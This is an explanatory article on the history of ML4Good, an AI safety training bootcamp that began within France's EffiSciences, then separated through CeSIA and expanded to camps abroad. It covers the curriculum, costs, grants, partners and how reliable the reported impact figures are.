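# ML4Good: separation from EffiSciences and expansion beyond France

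## What was ML4Good when EffiSciences ran it?

ML4Good, short for Machine Learning for Good, runs free residential bootcamps for people who want to work on AI safety, which aims to reduce the risks, especially catastrophic ones, from advanced AI systems. Over about ten days, participants learn how modern AI systems work and why some researchers think they are dangerous, and start small projects of their own. People in AI safety call this kind of work field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that more of them work on the problem. The programme began in France in 2022 as a project of the non-profit EffiSciences. Groups in other countries began copying it in 2023, and it became a separate organisation around the end of 2024.

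EffiSciences began in January 2022. Its stated mission was to mobilise scientific research against the most pressing problems of the century, and by mid-2023 about 20 volunteers and 4 employees were working on three of them: AI safety, biological risks and climate change. These figures come from *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit*, a progress report of 30 June 2023 by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet. It is the fullest account of the early camps, but all three writers belonged to the group they were describing, and the report ends with an appeal for funds.

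EffiSciences did much of its work in French universities, and not all of it concerned AI. In January 2023, for instance, ENS de Lyon gave the group 45 minutes of a student programme to introduce socially engaged research, before sessions on subjects including climate change and biorisks (ENS de Lyon, 2023).

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (spelled Ségerie in the progress report) headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024. In his CV, he writes that he founded ML4Good, designed its curriculum and personally led the first French camps. Carolina Oliveira, who joined ML4Good's staff later, told Gergő Gaspar in an interview that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp to learn what would get people to commit to AI safety for the long term, and had found the bootcamp the most cost-effective. Oliveira's account is second-hand, but the unit's own figures from 2023 allow a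 partial check.

### Ten days in a rented house

In June 2022, EffiSciences published the first call for applicants, inviting French speakers to a free bootcamp in France. It would choose the place and date once it knew when the applicants were available. In the call, EffiSciences described itself as "EA-adjacent", meaning close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

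By June 2023, the camps had a settled format. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees stayed in a lodge, usually in the countryside, and spent most of their waking hours on the programme. Technical sessions took up about seven hours a day in the first part of the camp. In the evenings, trainees heard summaries of the arguments about AI risk, talks on the safety literature and presentations by machine learning researchers. Towards the end, they moved from coding to reading and small projects.

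A French brochure for one of the early camps, EffiSciences' *ML for Good*, sets out the plan day by day. (It advertises nine days; the afternoon of arrival, with a barbecue, makes ten.)

- On day 1 trainees learned the basics of PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and used it to write ResNet, a well-known image-recognition network, from scratch.
- Day 2 went to optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In the afternoon trainees attacked networks, with inputs designed to fool them and with hidden "backdoors".
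- On day 3 they built GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and the trainees wrote it from scratch, coding in groups with instructors on hand.
- Day 4 was for experiments on language models, and day 5 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, followed by a free afternoon.
- Day 6 covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network.
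- On day 7 trainees reviewed the AI safety literature and argued over rival research agendas. They chose a project on day 8 and worked on it through day 9.

The entry requirements were fairly low. Applicants needed strong motivation, a little coding experience, a year of university-level mathematics and a wish to improve the world, and EffiSciences encouraged anyone unsure about their coding to apply. The camp was free, and the organisers could also cover travel.

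Very little of the technical material was new. Most of it came from the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran in Berkeley, California, in January and August of 2022. Segerie had been a teaching assistant there. According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, the January round had 28 participants, who programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week. Like the French participants, they wrote ResNet, optimisers and GPT-2 from scratch. They also built a simple clone of PyTorch and learned to split the training of a large model across many processors, two exercises that the French programme left out. Three weeks at that pace comes to at least 120 hours of coding, and the French programme had roughly a third of that, about 42 hours over six seven-hour days.

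The evenings drew on a different course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a part-time online introduction to the risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of work. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* advertised a round for early 2023 with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week. MLAB had almost no such material, and its participants were surprised by how little the main curriculum dealt with alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Redwood answered that safety research on machine learning systems needs much the same skills as any other work on them. Many of the students EffiSciences was recruiting had yet to be persuaded that there was a problem, so its course had to include the case for worrying.

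That difference also explains the camp's length. Redwood wanted people who were already strong programmers, and it hired three of its first participants. Dana and colleagues thought that a camp had most of its effect by getting people started in AI safety, and much less by teaching them "a ton of things about technical ML". If so, a second and third week would increase a bootcamp's cost more than the number of people it recruits, and trainees can learn the rest in study groups and hackathons after they return home.

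### The June 2023 results

By the end of June 2023, EffiSciences had run two French camps for a total of 36 participants, and it counted 16 of them (44%) as "highly involved" in AI safety. It also estimated what it called the counterfactual full-time equivalent, which is how much full-time work on AI safety people would do in the coming months that they would not have done without the programme. Someone who moves from no work on AI safety to half of each week would add 0.5. The estimate for the two camps was 7.4, or 3.7 each.

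Dana and colleagues translate this as 3.7 "new full-time persons" per camp, which is generous. If the 7.4 equivalents belong to the 16 people counted as highly involved, each contributed a little under half a full-time post on average. Not all of it was ordinary work. Across all its activities, the unit counted 43 highly engaged people, adding up to 23 full-time equivalents, and it included people who were still studying, writing blog posts or helping to teach courses, as well as those in internships and policy jobs. That total also includes the founders' own work, on the reasoning that they would not have done it without the unit.

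The organisers put the cost of a camp at about €900 per participant. For 36 participants, that is €32,400, or roughly €4,400 for each of the 7.4 full-time equivalents. There are reasons to doubt both the total cost and the number of full-time equivalents, so this very low figure may not be accurate.

The cost is the easier side to check. Dana and colleagues do not itemise the €900, which implies a budget of only €16,200 for a camp of 18. When Oliveira spoke to Gaspar about two years later, the average was about €30,000 for a camp of around 20. Staff were the largest expense, and the cheapest camp Oliveira mentioned had cost €22,000. Oliveira also thought the early camps had probably cost more each than the later ones, because the organisers set each one up separately. The most likely explanation is that the €900 left out some or all of the teachers' and organisers' time, though prices and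 staffing may have changed too. At €30,000 a camp, an equivalent would have cost about €8,100.

The estimate of impact is less reliable. The people who ran the camps made it themselves, and they looked only months ahead, when many of the students had not yet chosen a career. It is also unclear how many months of work one equivalent represents. Either price was good value for someone who stays in the field for a decade, but not for someone who leaves after one spring.

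The organisers also reported no comparison group. Measuring what the camp changed would require knowing what similar people did without it, such as the applicants whom EffiSciences narrowly turned down. The lack of a comparison was, and still is, normal for the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 other training programmes and found that none had published one. Without a comparison, a programme that picks the keenest applicants may find them working on AI safety afterwards whether or not it helped them. EffiSciences was more exposed to this problem than most. Strong motivation came first among its entry requirements, and Dana and colleagues advised other organisers to concentrate on a very small number of people who are recognisable in advance because they are exceptionally bright or motivated, and who are therefore also the most likely to have entered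 the field without the camp.

In the organisers' favour, they tried to subtract what would have happened anyway, whereas many programmes report only raw placements. They also left out whatever the camps abroad had achieved. Their argument that France was neglected has some force too, since a gifted student in Paris in 2022 had far fewer routes into AI safety than one in Berkeley. Even so, the published record doesn't rule out that the true figure was half of theirs and that the camps cost €30,000 each. The price would then be over €16,000, nearly four times the headline sum.

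### Why the organisers preferred the camp

The argument for favoring the camp over the unit's other activities does not depend on the exact number. EffiSciences tried many activities in roughly its first year, and Dana and colleagues reported on each.

| Activity | Scale by June 2023 | What the organisers reported |
|---|---|---|
| ML4Good camps | 2 camps, 36 participants | 16 highly involved |
| Turing Seminar, an accredited university course | 3 courses, 40 students | 5 looking to learn more, 2 due to teach the course next |
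| One-day version of the seminar | 3 days, 45 students | No count of people who became involved |
| EffiSciences' own hackathons | 2 events, about 150 students | 3 highly involved |
| Hackathons hosted for Apart Research, an AI safety group | 4 events | 3 prizes, no finished publication |
| Introductory talks | 250 students | About 10 still in contact |
| Lovelace study groups | 4 groups of 5 | Did not work well |

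Only 2% of students at EffiSciences' own hackathons became highly involved, compared with 44% at the camps. Selection again explains part of the difference, since students who give up ten days of holiday to write a transformer differ from those who turn up to a hackathon. The gap is much smaller once cost is included. The hackathons cost about €12,000 in total, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved, compared with about €2,000 for the camps at the organisers' own price of €900 per student. If each camp cost €30,000, the two would be nearly level. Oliveira's claim about cost-effectiveness is therefore plausible, but the 2023 figures support it only if the €900 is about right.

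The organisers' explanations for the weaker results suggest what they thought the camp provided. They blamed the failure of the talks on the lack of quick feedback, and concluded that engaging people seems to require one-to-one contact. They thought the seminar suffered because many top students wanted an internship in France and could find none in AI safety, although it won the unit credibility with the universities. A camp offers ten days of close contact with teachers and fellow trainees, with time for conversations in which a student can learn that the field is open to beginners.

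This is what Dana and colleagues meant by "kickstarting", which they valued at least as much as teaching. They wanted trainees to realise that they could be doing meaningful work within two years. The results fit this argument but cannot confirm it, because a count of people who became involved does not separate those the camp persuaded from those it trained.

In November 2022 the unit set up the Lovelace groups so that students, most of them from an ML4Good camp, could continue projects independently. The groups that met online soon stopped meeting. Some members lost motivation, and nobody asked for the help on offer. Weekly in-person evenings at the École normale supérieure in Paris went better, growing from a couple of people to about 15. This complicates the argument for a short camp, since students' early progress evidently faded without the company of others. Even the trainees who kept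 going faced a shortage of internships and research places, and EffiSciences hoped to open some of its own.

It also wanted more camps. The next French one was to be held in Chaignes, 40 minutes from Paris, from 31 July to 9 August 2023, and EffiSciences advertised it in English because it had decided to recruit internationally. The unit proposed to let other groups organise the camps outside France. It had already helped a group in Lausanne, a spin-off of the first French camp, to hold one that February, and it was helping with another that ML4Good's *Apply to ML4G Germany* announced for late August. Any group that wanted a camp could ask EffiSciences for teachers, the programme, the coding notebooks and advice on logistics. Dana and colleagues had in mind countries where a community close to AI safety already existed but lacked the means to find its most promising people, and they named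 Italy and India as the next candidates.

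## How did ML4Good become a separate organisation?

ML4Good became a separate organisation in two steps. In 2024 the AI safety unit of EffiSciences became a new centre in Paris, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), and the ML4Good bootcamps moved with it. Around the end of that year the bootcamps left CeSIA and became an organisation with its own director, full-time staff and grants.

### From EffiSciences to CeSIA

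CeSIA dated its creation to March 2024 in the announcement that introduced it to an international audience late that year, but to May 2024 on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. CeSIA was not registered as a separate organisation at first, so a registration date doesn't settle which is right. Florent Berthet, who was both EffiSciences' executive director and CeSIA's head of operations, told a potential donor on Manifund to give the money to EffiSciences, because CeSIA was using EffiSciences' legal structure until the team registered a separate non-profit.

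Many of the people stayed the same too. Segerie became CeSIA's executive director, and Manuel Bimich, who had worked with the unit since its early days, became head of strategy. Public advocacy had not been a priority before, but CeSIA planned to make it a core activity, alongside technical projects with the organisations that would implement the EU's AI Act. On Manifund it set out a 12-month budget of $338,000, of which $74,000 was for programmes: $50,000 for research grants and internships, and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops. It listed bootcamps among the ways it would train people, but the budget had no line for them.

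Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked on the same page why such a small, new group was attempting advocacy, research and field-building at once, and whether it might be taking on too much. Berthet conceded that CeSIA might eventually have to narrow its work, but the team wanted to keep its field-building, which was running well after two years and helped to bring in volunteers.

By the time of the announcement, CeSIA planned to hand ML4Good to a dedicated organisation that would expand it to ten camps a year. CeSIA gave no reason for the move. It continued teaching through its university courses and textbook, and ML4Good probably differed from these in its geographic reach. CeSIA's immediate concern was France and Europe, whereas ML4Good had held a camp in Brazil in July 2024.

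ML4Good said it had set up an organisation so that it could have full-time staff and longer-term funding. It gave this reason in *Governance Curriculum Developer and Lead Instructor*, a job description from early 2025, which describes its earlier form as a network of camps that "proactive individuals" organised. The workload is clearer from a 2024 call for helpers, in which ML4Good looked for part-time organisers who would each work around 150 hours over four months. At that rate, ten camps a year would take 1,500 hours, which is most of a full-time job, and somebody would still have to recruit the organisers, look after the curriculum and find the money.

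### Legal status and board

The new organisation formed between late 2024 and early 2025. CeSIA described it as forthcoming but already named Nia Gardner as its executive director. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to ML4Good by name.

ML4Good's legal status is unclear. Neither its job description from early 2025 nor its advertisement for a director that August gives its legal form, country of registration or board members. In spring 2025, ML4Good's *ml4g is launching its first ever governance bootcamp* (2025) called it "a non-profit project", which could equally describe a registered charity or a project that works through another body, as CeSIA did at first. Its grants and advertised salaries are in pounds, but this is weak evidence that it is registered in Britain, because its staff can work from anywhere.

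Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good's board was "eager to make things happen quickly" and wanted participants who were ready to contribute right away, but did not name its members. CeSIA's announcement lists Alix Pham, Jonathan Claybrough and Milo Rignell as members of CeSIA's own board. The two organisations stayed close, and ML4Good appointed Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, and Claybrough to supervise the curriculum for its first governance camp.

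These gaps matter because a board normally appoints the director and is accountable for the finances, and in many countries a registered charity has to publish accounts. Most of what is known about ML4Good's spending comes from a single interview with an employee.

### Directors and staff

Gardner was working on ML4Good before the separation. Someone posting as "Nia", almost certainly Gardner, published the 2024 call for organisers. Oliveira arrived just after ML4Good became what Oliveira called "a full-time thing". In the first half of 2025, Gardner and Oliveira were its only full-time staff, and everyone else, including the teachers and teaching assistants, worked on contract.

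That was a small team for the plan. CeSIA had spoken of ten camps a year, and Oliveira expected 12 in 2025. By August the expected total was nine. Even nine would have been a sharp increase, since the Brazilian camp of July 2024 was only the ninth since 2022. If ML4Good did cut its plans, money was probably not the reason, because Oliveira had no complaints about funding. Staff time seems to have been the tighter limit. Oliveira found it very difficult to manage several camps at once, and had not found a system or enough support to prevent the mistakes that sometimes followed. Oliveira had left by the time Gaspar published the interview.

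In August 2025 ML4Good advertised a full-time, remote leadership post at £60,000 a year (*Executive Director / Co-Executive Director*, 2025). The double title leaves open whether the new director would replace or work alongside Gardner, whom applicants could write to with questions.

The director would handle accounts, hiring and fundraising, and would run camps from start to finish, which could include buying groceries or fixing the internet connection. The director would also work on strategic questions that ML4Good had evidently not settled, such as which regions and kinds of participant to prioritise. Other duties were to find better ways of reaching applicants, develop new programmes and partnerships, and evaluate the organisation's impact.

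Applicants did not need extensive knowledge of AI safety, because Segerie supervised the curriculum and technical staff could develop it while the director managed the project. This makes sense for an organisation whose main difficulty was logistics, and it widened the field of candidates. But choosing participants requires a view of what AI safety most needs. A director without one would have to rely on Segerie or the board for some of the most important decisions, which would make the separation less complete in practice than it was formally.

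It is unclear who got the job, or who led ML4Good in late 2026. The organisation was still active in September 2026, when it helped run a five-day seminar for legal, governance and risk professionals, as Hernandez reported in *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (2026). Teachers had until 22 November to apply for camps in the first quarter of 2027, according to a form from ML4Good (2026), but the form does not include a director's name.

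### From single camps to a two-year grant

Before the separation, ML4Good mostly received funding one camp at a time, and organisers in Germany and Switzerland obtained grants themselves. Some camps had support from Erasmus+, the European Union's programme for education, training, youth and sport. CeSIA and ML4Good both mention this support but don't give an amount. Erasmus+ is the main known exception to ML4Good's reliance on donors who already cared about AI risk.

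The new organisation's main known backer was Open Philanthropy, a large American funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. According to Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good* (2025), it recommended a grant of £114,504 in January 2025 for in-person camps to help early-career professionals develop skills in machine learning and AI alignment. It had also supported ML4Good in May 2024, before ML4Good became a separate organisation. At Oliveira's average of €30,000 a camp, the January grant was enough for four or five camps.

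A much larger grant followed, of £709,496 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, describes the grant's purpose in the same words and gives no date except that it came after the January support. The two grants total exactly £824,000, or about $1.1 million. Since neither amount is round on its own, the round total may mean that Open Philanthropy approved a single budget and released the first part early, though this is a guess.

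An organisation with two years of funding can more easily employ people, keep its better teachers and book houses well ahead than one that needs a separate grant for each camp. The funding also made ML4Good dependent on one funder. CeSIA did not name Open Philanthropy among its main funders, which included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the split left the two organisations with different main funders. If the larger grant began in 2025, it will run out in 2027. No grant to ML4Good from 2026 is known.

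### What a camp costs

Oliveira would not disclose ML4Good's yearly budget but gave Gaspar several figures for individual camps.

| Camp | Total cost | Participants | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest mentioned, eight days | €22,000 | 20 | €1,100 |
| Average | about €30,000 | about 20 | about €1,500 |
| Most expensive mentioned | about €40,000 | 26 | about €1,540 |

All of these are above the €900 per participant that EffiSciences reported in 2023. The most expensive camp had four empty places. With the planned 30 participants, it would have cost about €1,330 each. Larger camps don't save much per participant, because they need a bigger venue and more teaching assistants.

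Staff were the largest expense, followed by the venue. In its 2024 call for helpers, ML4Good expected each teaching assistant to spend about 15 hours preparing and then work about nine hours a day for ten days, with some time off, or roughly 100 hours in all. Four assistants and one organiser would work about 550 hours, or more than 27 for each of 20 participants, not counting the head teacher and the chef ML4Good hired to cook vegan meals.

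The head teacher is also a substantial cost. ML4Good's *Teacher, Technical AI Safety / AI Governance and Strategy* (2026), a listing for eight-day camps, gives the pay as $3,302 without specifying the period. If that is the fee for one camp, one teacher's pay is about a tenth of an average camp budget.

Camps cost less to staff when the assistants are experienced, because fewer are needed. Oliveira thought two experienced assistants could look after 20 people but two new ones would struggle, and some camps had four. ML4Good also sometimes used a second teacher who was learning to lead a camp, to prepare for new regions. Expansion therefore adds staffing costs, on top of the differences in rent between an expensive country like the UK and cheaper ones like Brazil and Colombia.

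Oliveira supposed that camps had cost more before the separation, but joined only afterwards and gave no earlier figures to compare. The idea is plausible, because each new organiser had to work out how to find a house, screen applicants, brief the participants and arrange their travel, and might then leave with what they had learned. A permanent team can reuse the same forms, guides and contacts.

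The comparison also depends on whether the €30,000 includes a share of the two full-time salaries. When Gaspar asked about costs, the staff Oliveira mentioned were teachers, assistants and a chef. The two-year grant comes to roughly €408,000 a year, at about €1.15 to the pound. Nine camps at €30,000 each would take €270,000 of that and leave €138,000, about the cost of two salaries at the £60,000 that ML4Good later advertised for its director. This suggests that the €30,000 average excludes the full-time salaries, though the match is rough and may be a coincidence.

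In that case the two salaries would add about €15,000 to the cost of each camp. Oliveira would be right about the full cost only if the earlier camps had cost more than €45,000 each, which seems unlikely because part-timers organised them. The stronger argument for full-time staff is that they allowed ML4Good to hold more camps. Holding more camps also lowers the salary cost per camp, which would be about €11,500 over the 12 camps that Oliveira expected.

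## How did the camps spread beyond France, and what did local partners do?

Organisers in Switzerland, Germany and the UK held the first camps abroad in 2023 and 2024, with grants they had obtained themselves and a programme modelled on the French one. After the separation, ML4Good's central team took over funding and the choice of regions, and outside Europe it usually worked with a local partner. The Brazilian camp of July 2024 came between the two arrangements.

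ML4Good normally announced a camp in a call for applicants and seldom reported afterwards that it had happened. The best confirmation is CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*, which lists completed courses that used CeSIA's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. In October 2025 the list had 15 entries for ML4Good, without dates or local partners. The table below counts a camp as held if it is on that list or if an organiser or participant described it afterwards. The table includes European camps for which ML4Good named no country, some of which may have been in France.

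| Date | Place | Local organiser or partner | Track | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Switzerland | Lausanne AI Alignment (LAIA) | Technical | Held |
| 24 August–3 September 2023 | Germany | Yannick Mühlhäuser, Evander Hammer and Nia Gardner | Technical | Held |
| Planned for September 2023 | Switzerland | Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp, probably LAIA's second camp | Technical | Held |
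| Probably first half of 2024 | UK | ML4Good UK | Technical | Held |
| 18–28 July 2024 | Brazil | Condor Initiative | Technical | Held |
| 31 August–10 September 2024 | UK | ML4Good UK | Technical | Held |
| 23 September–3 October 2024 | Germany | Effective Altruism Germany received the grant | Technical | Held |
| 11–21 April 2025 | Colombia | AI Safety Colombia | Technical | Held |
| 16–26 May 2025 | Western Europe | None named | Technical | Probably held |
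| 6–16 June 2025 | Central Europe | None named | Technical | Probably held |
| 20–28 September 2025 | Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Hub | Technical and governance content | Held |
| By October 2025 | Canada | None named | Not stated | Held |
| 11–19 April 2026 | Western Europe | None named | Technical | Announced |
| 17–25 April 2026 | South Africa (two camps) | AI Safety South Africa | One technical, one Governance & Strategy | Announced |
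| 4–12 May 2026 | Europe | None named | Governance & Strategy | Announced |
| 6–14 May 2026 | Central Europe | None named | Technical | Announced |
| 1–9 June 2026 | Canada | None named | Technical | Announced |
| 2–10 September 2026 | UK | None named | Technical | Announced |
| Date to follow, 2026 | East Asia | None named | Not stated | Promised |

In 2023 EffiSciences named Italy and India as its next candidates, but neither is known to have hosted a camp. Italians could apply to the West European camp of May 2025, which may have been in Italy, but ML4Good's call for applications didn't give a venue. In India, a group called AI Safety India ran an eight-week course from the same textbook. *Reflections on ML4Good*, by a participant in the 2024 German camp, mentions hopes of reaching India, the US and the Philippines.

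### Copying the French camp

LAIA, which grew out of the first French camp, is a student group at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, a Swiss technical university. It held a camp in February 2023, only eight months after EffiSciences' first call for applicants, and by June it was planning another for September. The September camp was probably the Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp, which CeSIA lists as an ML4Good camp.

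Dana and colleagues name three organisers who worked with EffiSciences in Germany: Mühlhäuser, Hammer and Gardner. Gardner later became the first executive director of ML4Good as a separate organisation. The German programme followed the French one fairly closely. In its call for applicants, ML4Good described seven days of deep learning and three of safety literature and projects. The camp had its own website, and its participants came from six countries, according to CeSIA.

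Expanding this way cost EffiSciences little because local organisers found the house and the money. But a country got a camp only if people there were already willing to organise one. EffiSciences accepted this limit in 2023. By 2024, ML4Good wanted to reach regions with few opportunities in the field, where it could not expect a group like LAIA to come forward unprompted, so it advertised for partners.

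### Grants to local organisers

Open Philanthropy paid for several of the copied camps directly. The amounts come from its grant pages, including *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp*, and the dates come from Good Ventures' *Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp* (2023) and *Effective Altruism Germany* (2024).

| Recipient | Date | Grant | Camps | Dollars per camp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAIA, via Effective Altruism Geneva | Not given | $21,092 | 1 | 21,092 |
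| Swiss AI Safety Summer Camp | August 2023 | CHF 45,165 | 1 | 51,248 |
| Effective Altruism Germany | May 2024 | €53,000 | 1 | about 57,000 |
| Dandelion Labs, for ML4Good UK | Not given | £82,300 | 2 | about 52,400 |

The German grant followed earlier support in June 2023, but Open Philanthropy does not give the amount of that support on the same page. The German grant was probably the "May 2024 support" that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it made its first grant to ML4Good after its separation from EffiSciences.

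These grants give some indication of what the camps cost. The LAIA grant, which probably paid for the February 2023 camp, is close to the cost of a camp for about 20 people at EffiSciences' figure of €900 per participant. The other three work out at more than $50,000 a camp, well above Oliveira's average of €30,000. The German camp of 2024 had 25 participants, five teaching assistants, three organisers and a cook, according to *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024*, a participant's account. If the whole €53,000 went on that camp, it cost €2,120 per participant.

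The German grant was larger than even the roughly €45,000 that a 2025 camp probably cost, including its share of full-time salaries, so Oliveira may have been right that the earlier camps cost more. But the organisers may not have spent the whole grant.

From January 2025, Open Philanthropy's known grants went to ML4Good itself, so a group in Lausanne or Berlin that wanted to hold a camp had to persuade ML4Good. Previously, the group could apply for money and hold a camp if it succeeded.

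### Brazil, July 2024

The camp in Brazil was the first outside Europe. In its call for partners, ML4Good gave its work there with Condor Initiative as an example of the partnerships it wanted. It asked each organisation for somebody to look for a venue, publicise the camp in the country and attend it, though it was open to other arrangements. In return, the partner would get a finished programme and access to experienced teachers. ML4Good did not say how it and Condor divided the work, but Condor's share was presumably similar to what ML4Good asked of other partners.

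According to ML4Good's call, the camp was for people in Brazil and surrounding countries who had some coding experience and wanted to work on AI safety. Participants would build GPT-2 as the French trainees had, hear talks on governance and spend two and a half days on a project. They would also get career planning and one-to-one mentoring at the end.

CeSIA reported that the camp "created and reactivated" four AI safety groups in Latin America, but it listed five names: Argentina, Colombia, AI Safety Brazil, ImpactRio, and ImpactUSP at the University of São Paulo. It may have counted AI Safety Brazil and ImpactRio as one group. CeSIA did not say which groups were new and which were reactivated, and it gave no membership figures. It was writing only a few months after the camp, too early to know whether the groups would last.

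Even so, if one ordinary-sized camp started or revived four groups, those groups may matter more than the camp's effect on its participants' careers, because they can recruit people who never attended a camp and help run the next one.

### Colombia, April 2025

That may be what happened in Colombia. Nine months after the Brazilian camp, ML4Good held another with AI Safety Colombia, open to people from anywhere in Latin America, with the same basic requirements and much the same programme. CeSIA's list of completed courses includes a "first ML4Good bootcamp in Latin America" that is separate from the Brazilian camp and comes after it. This is almost certainly the Colombian camp, even though the Brazilian one was earlier.

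AI Safety Colombia was probably the Colombian group that CeSIA had credited to the Brazilian camp. If so, the sequence resembles the one in Lausanne, where a camp led to a group that helped produce another camp. But neither ML4Good nor CeSIA says whether anyone from the Brazilian camp organised the Colombian one. The group may also have existed before July 2024, in which case the Brazilian camp at most encouraged it.

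### The division of work after the separation

ML4Good now had a director run each camp from start to finish, which centralised much of the work that the organisers in Germany and Switzerland had done. Applicants for the summer 2026 season filled in one form for all the camps, and teachers applied centrally for whole seasons. Central recruitment lets ML4Good send an experienced teacher to a country that has none.

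Partners still did a good deal in Singapore. Valerie Pang of the Singapore AI Safety Hub was the main coordinator of the September 2025 camp, according to *Experience report ML4Good bootcamp Singapore Sep 25*, by a participant. Jia Yang, another local contact, provided the venue for the second day. Pang seems to have done more than the help with operations that ML4Good had asked of partners in 2024. The camp's 14 participants came from Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, China and Japan. The usual number is about 20, but a smaller group would not be surprising for a first camp on a new continent.

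Less is known about the other partners. EA Opportunities Board's *Spring '26 bootcamps*, an advertisement on a jobs and courses site, names AI Safety South Africa as a local partner without describing its work. The site labels the text as AI-generated, so this is fairly weak evidence. ML4Good named no partner for Canada in either year. A student group at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver had run reading groups from CeSIA's textbook, but nothing connects it to the camp.

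From 2025 onwards, all identifiable partners were outside Europe, probably because ML4Good's staff and former participants already knew Europe well enough to find houses and applicants there. A local group would save them much more work in Bogotá or Cape Town.

### A camp for each region

ML4Good expects people to apply to a camp in their own part of the world. In its summer 2026 application form, it explains that this is meant to reduce travel and build regional connections and communities. People with no camp in their region can register their interest in a future one, and ML4Good encourages people to apply even if they are unsure which camp, if any, they belong to. It applies the same rule in its *Autumn '26 Re-application*, a form for people who were accepted for an earlier camp but could not attend.

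The rule reversed EffiSciences' 2023 policy of recruiting internationally, even though Dana and colleagues had been impressed by the people who applied. Restrictions came gradually. The Brazilian call mentioned surrounding countries, and in March 2025 *ML4Good West & Central Europe* (carolinaollive, 2025, almost certainly Carolina Oliveira) listed 19 countries for one camp and 21 for the other. Germany was on neither list. When a reader asked why, ML4Good replied that it would accept Germans for the western camp and might still hold a German camp by the end of the year. There is no sign that it held one. By summer 2026, Europeans could apply to any camp on the continent.

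In 2023 the German organisers promised to pay the travel costs of anyone who could not otherwise come. Two years later, Oliveira told Gaspar that ML4Good limited travel support to €180 per participant. That covers a train ticket or a cheap flight within Europe, but rarely a flight from another continent. Without the regional rule, the limit would favour applicants who could pay the rest themselves.

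The argument about communities is the stronger one. EffiSciences' study groups had lasted longer in person than online, and the groups in Lausanne and Latin America formed among people who could meet after the camp. The argument is less convincing for very large regions, since participants from Japan and Singapore, about 5,000 kilometres apart, are unlikely to meet often. The rule also means that a strong applicant in a region without a camp has to wait, perhaps for years, while a weaker one elsewhere gets a place.

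### How many camps were there?

CeSIA captioned a photograph from Brazil "ML4Good 9". That number fits if the eight earlier camps were three in France, two in Switzerland, one in Germany, one in the UK and one funded by Erasmus+, whose location CeSIA does not give. Two more camps later in 2024, in the UK and Germany, bring the total to 11. This agrees with CeSIA's statement near the end of that year that others had reproduced the camp "over 10 times", if CeSIA was loosely including the French camps.

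In August 2025 ML4Good counted 15 camps and over 300 alumni. The additional four camps are the one in Colombia, the two in Europe in May and June, and the first governance camp, which Oliveira said would be in France in July. The alumni figure is also plausible, at just over 20 per camp.

CeSIA's list also has 15 ML4Good entries, but a different 15. It includes Singapore and Canada, which ML4Good could not yet have counted in August, and leaves out the second French camp and LAIA's first. It also puts an unspecified "European bootcamp" before the Colombian one, although both European camps announced for 2025 were due after it. The list may be out of order. If it isn't, there was an extra camp in winter 2024–25, and ML4Good either cancelled one of the two European camps it had announced or did not count it.

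The annual totals for 2025 are harder to reconcile. In August, ML4Good expected to hold nine camps that year, down from Oliveira's figure of 12. If it had held four by then, five remained for the last four months. Only two of those are known, in Singapore and Canada, which brings the total to six. The other three may have taken place without leaving a public record, or ML4Good may have reduced its plans a second time, so nine is best treated as a forecast.

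### Europe and elsewhere in 2026

ML4Good announced six camps for spring 2026, three of them outside Europe: two in South Africa and one in Canada. The South African camps had different tracks but the same dates, which would allow them to share a partner and perhaps a venue. They also overlapped with the West European camp from 17 to 19 April, when three camps would have been running at once.

For the next season, ML4Good (2026) announced four camps between 2 September and 27 October, one in the UK and three in France. EA Opportunities Board's *Technical Bootcamp (Fall 2026)* places the British camp in the Midlands and the French technical camp near Lyon. No two camps overlapped, so a small staff could attend all four in turn, which it could not have done in April.

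Over a full year, the balance between camps in Europe and elsewhere hardly changed. Three of the ten camps announced for 2026 were outside Europe, compared with three of the nine that ML4Good expected in 2025. Ten camps a year was also CeSIA's original goal, though the announcement does not confirm that the 2026 camps took place.

In its summer announcement, ML4Good expected to add a date for a camp in East Asia within a week and asked people in Asia to watch for it. No later announcement or participant's account of the camp has come to light, so it is uncertain whether ML4Good ever held it.

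## How did its aims and participants change, and what is known of the results?

ML4Good began by introducing students to AI safety. By 2025 it wanted people who could soon take a job in the field. It changed how it selected participants to match, shortened the camps and added programmes for people who don't write code. Evidence on the results is limited, consisting mostly of a few participants' accounts, two lists of places where alumni have worked and one before-and-after rating.

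### From students to professionals

Oliveira told Gaspar that the early camps were mainly for students at the founder's university, probably at master's and PhD level. Oliveira was not there and was partly guessing, but the account fits what EffiSciences reported in 2023. A software engineer at the British camp in September 2024 found that most of the other participants were still students about to finish a degree or people who had just finished one.

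Oliveira said the change came in roughly the year before the interview, partly because ML4Good's staff and board had come to expect advanced AI sooner. The board therefore wanted people who could start work without going through several fellowships. Oliveira also said that people with work experience were easier to place, because many of the jobs were not academic.

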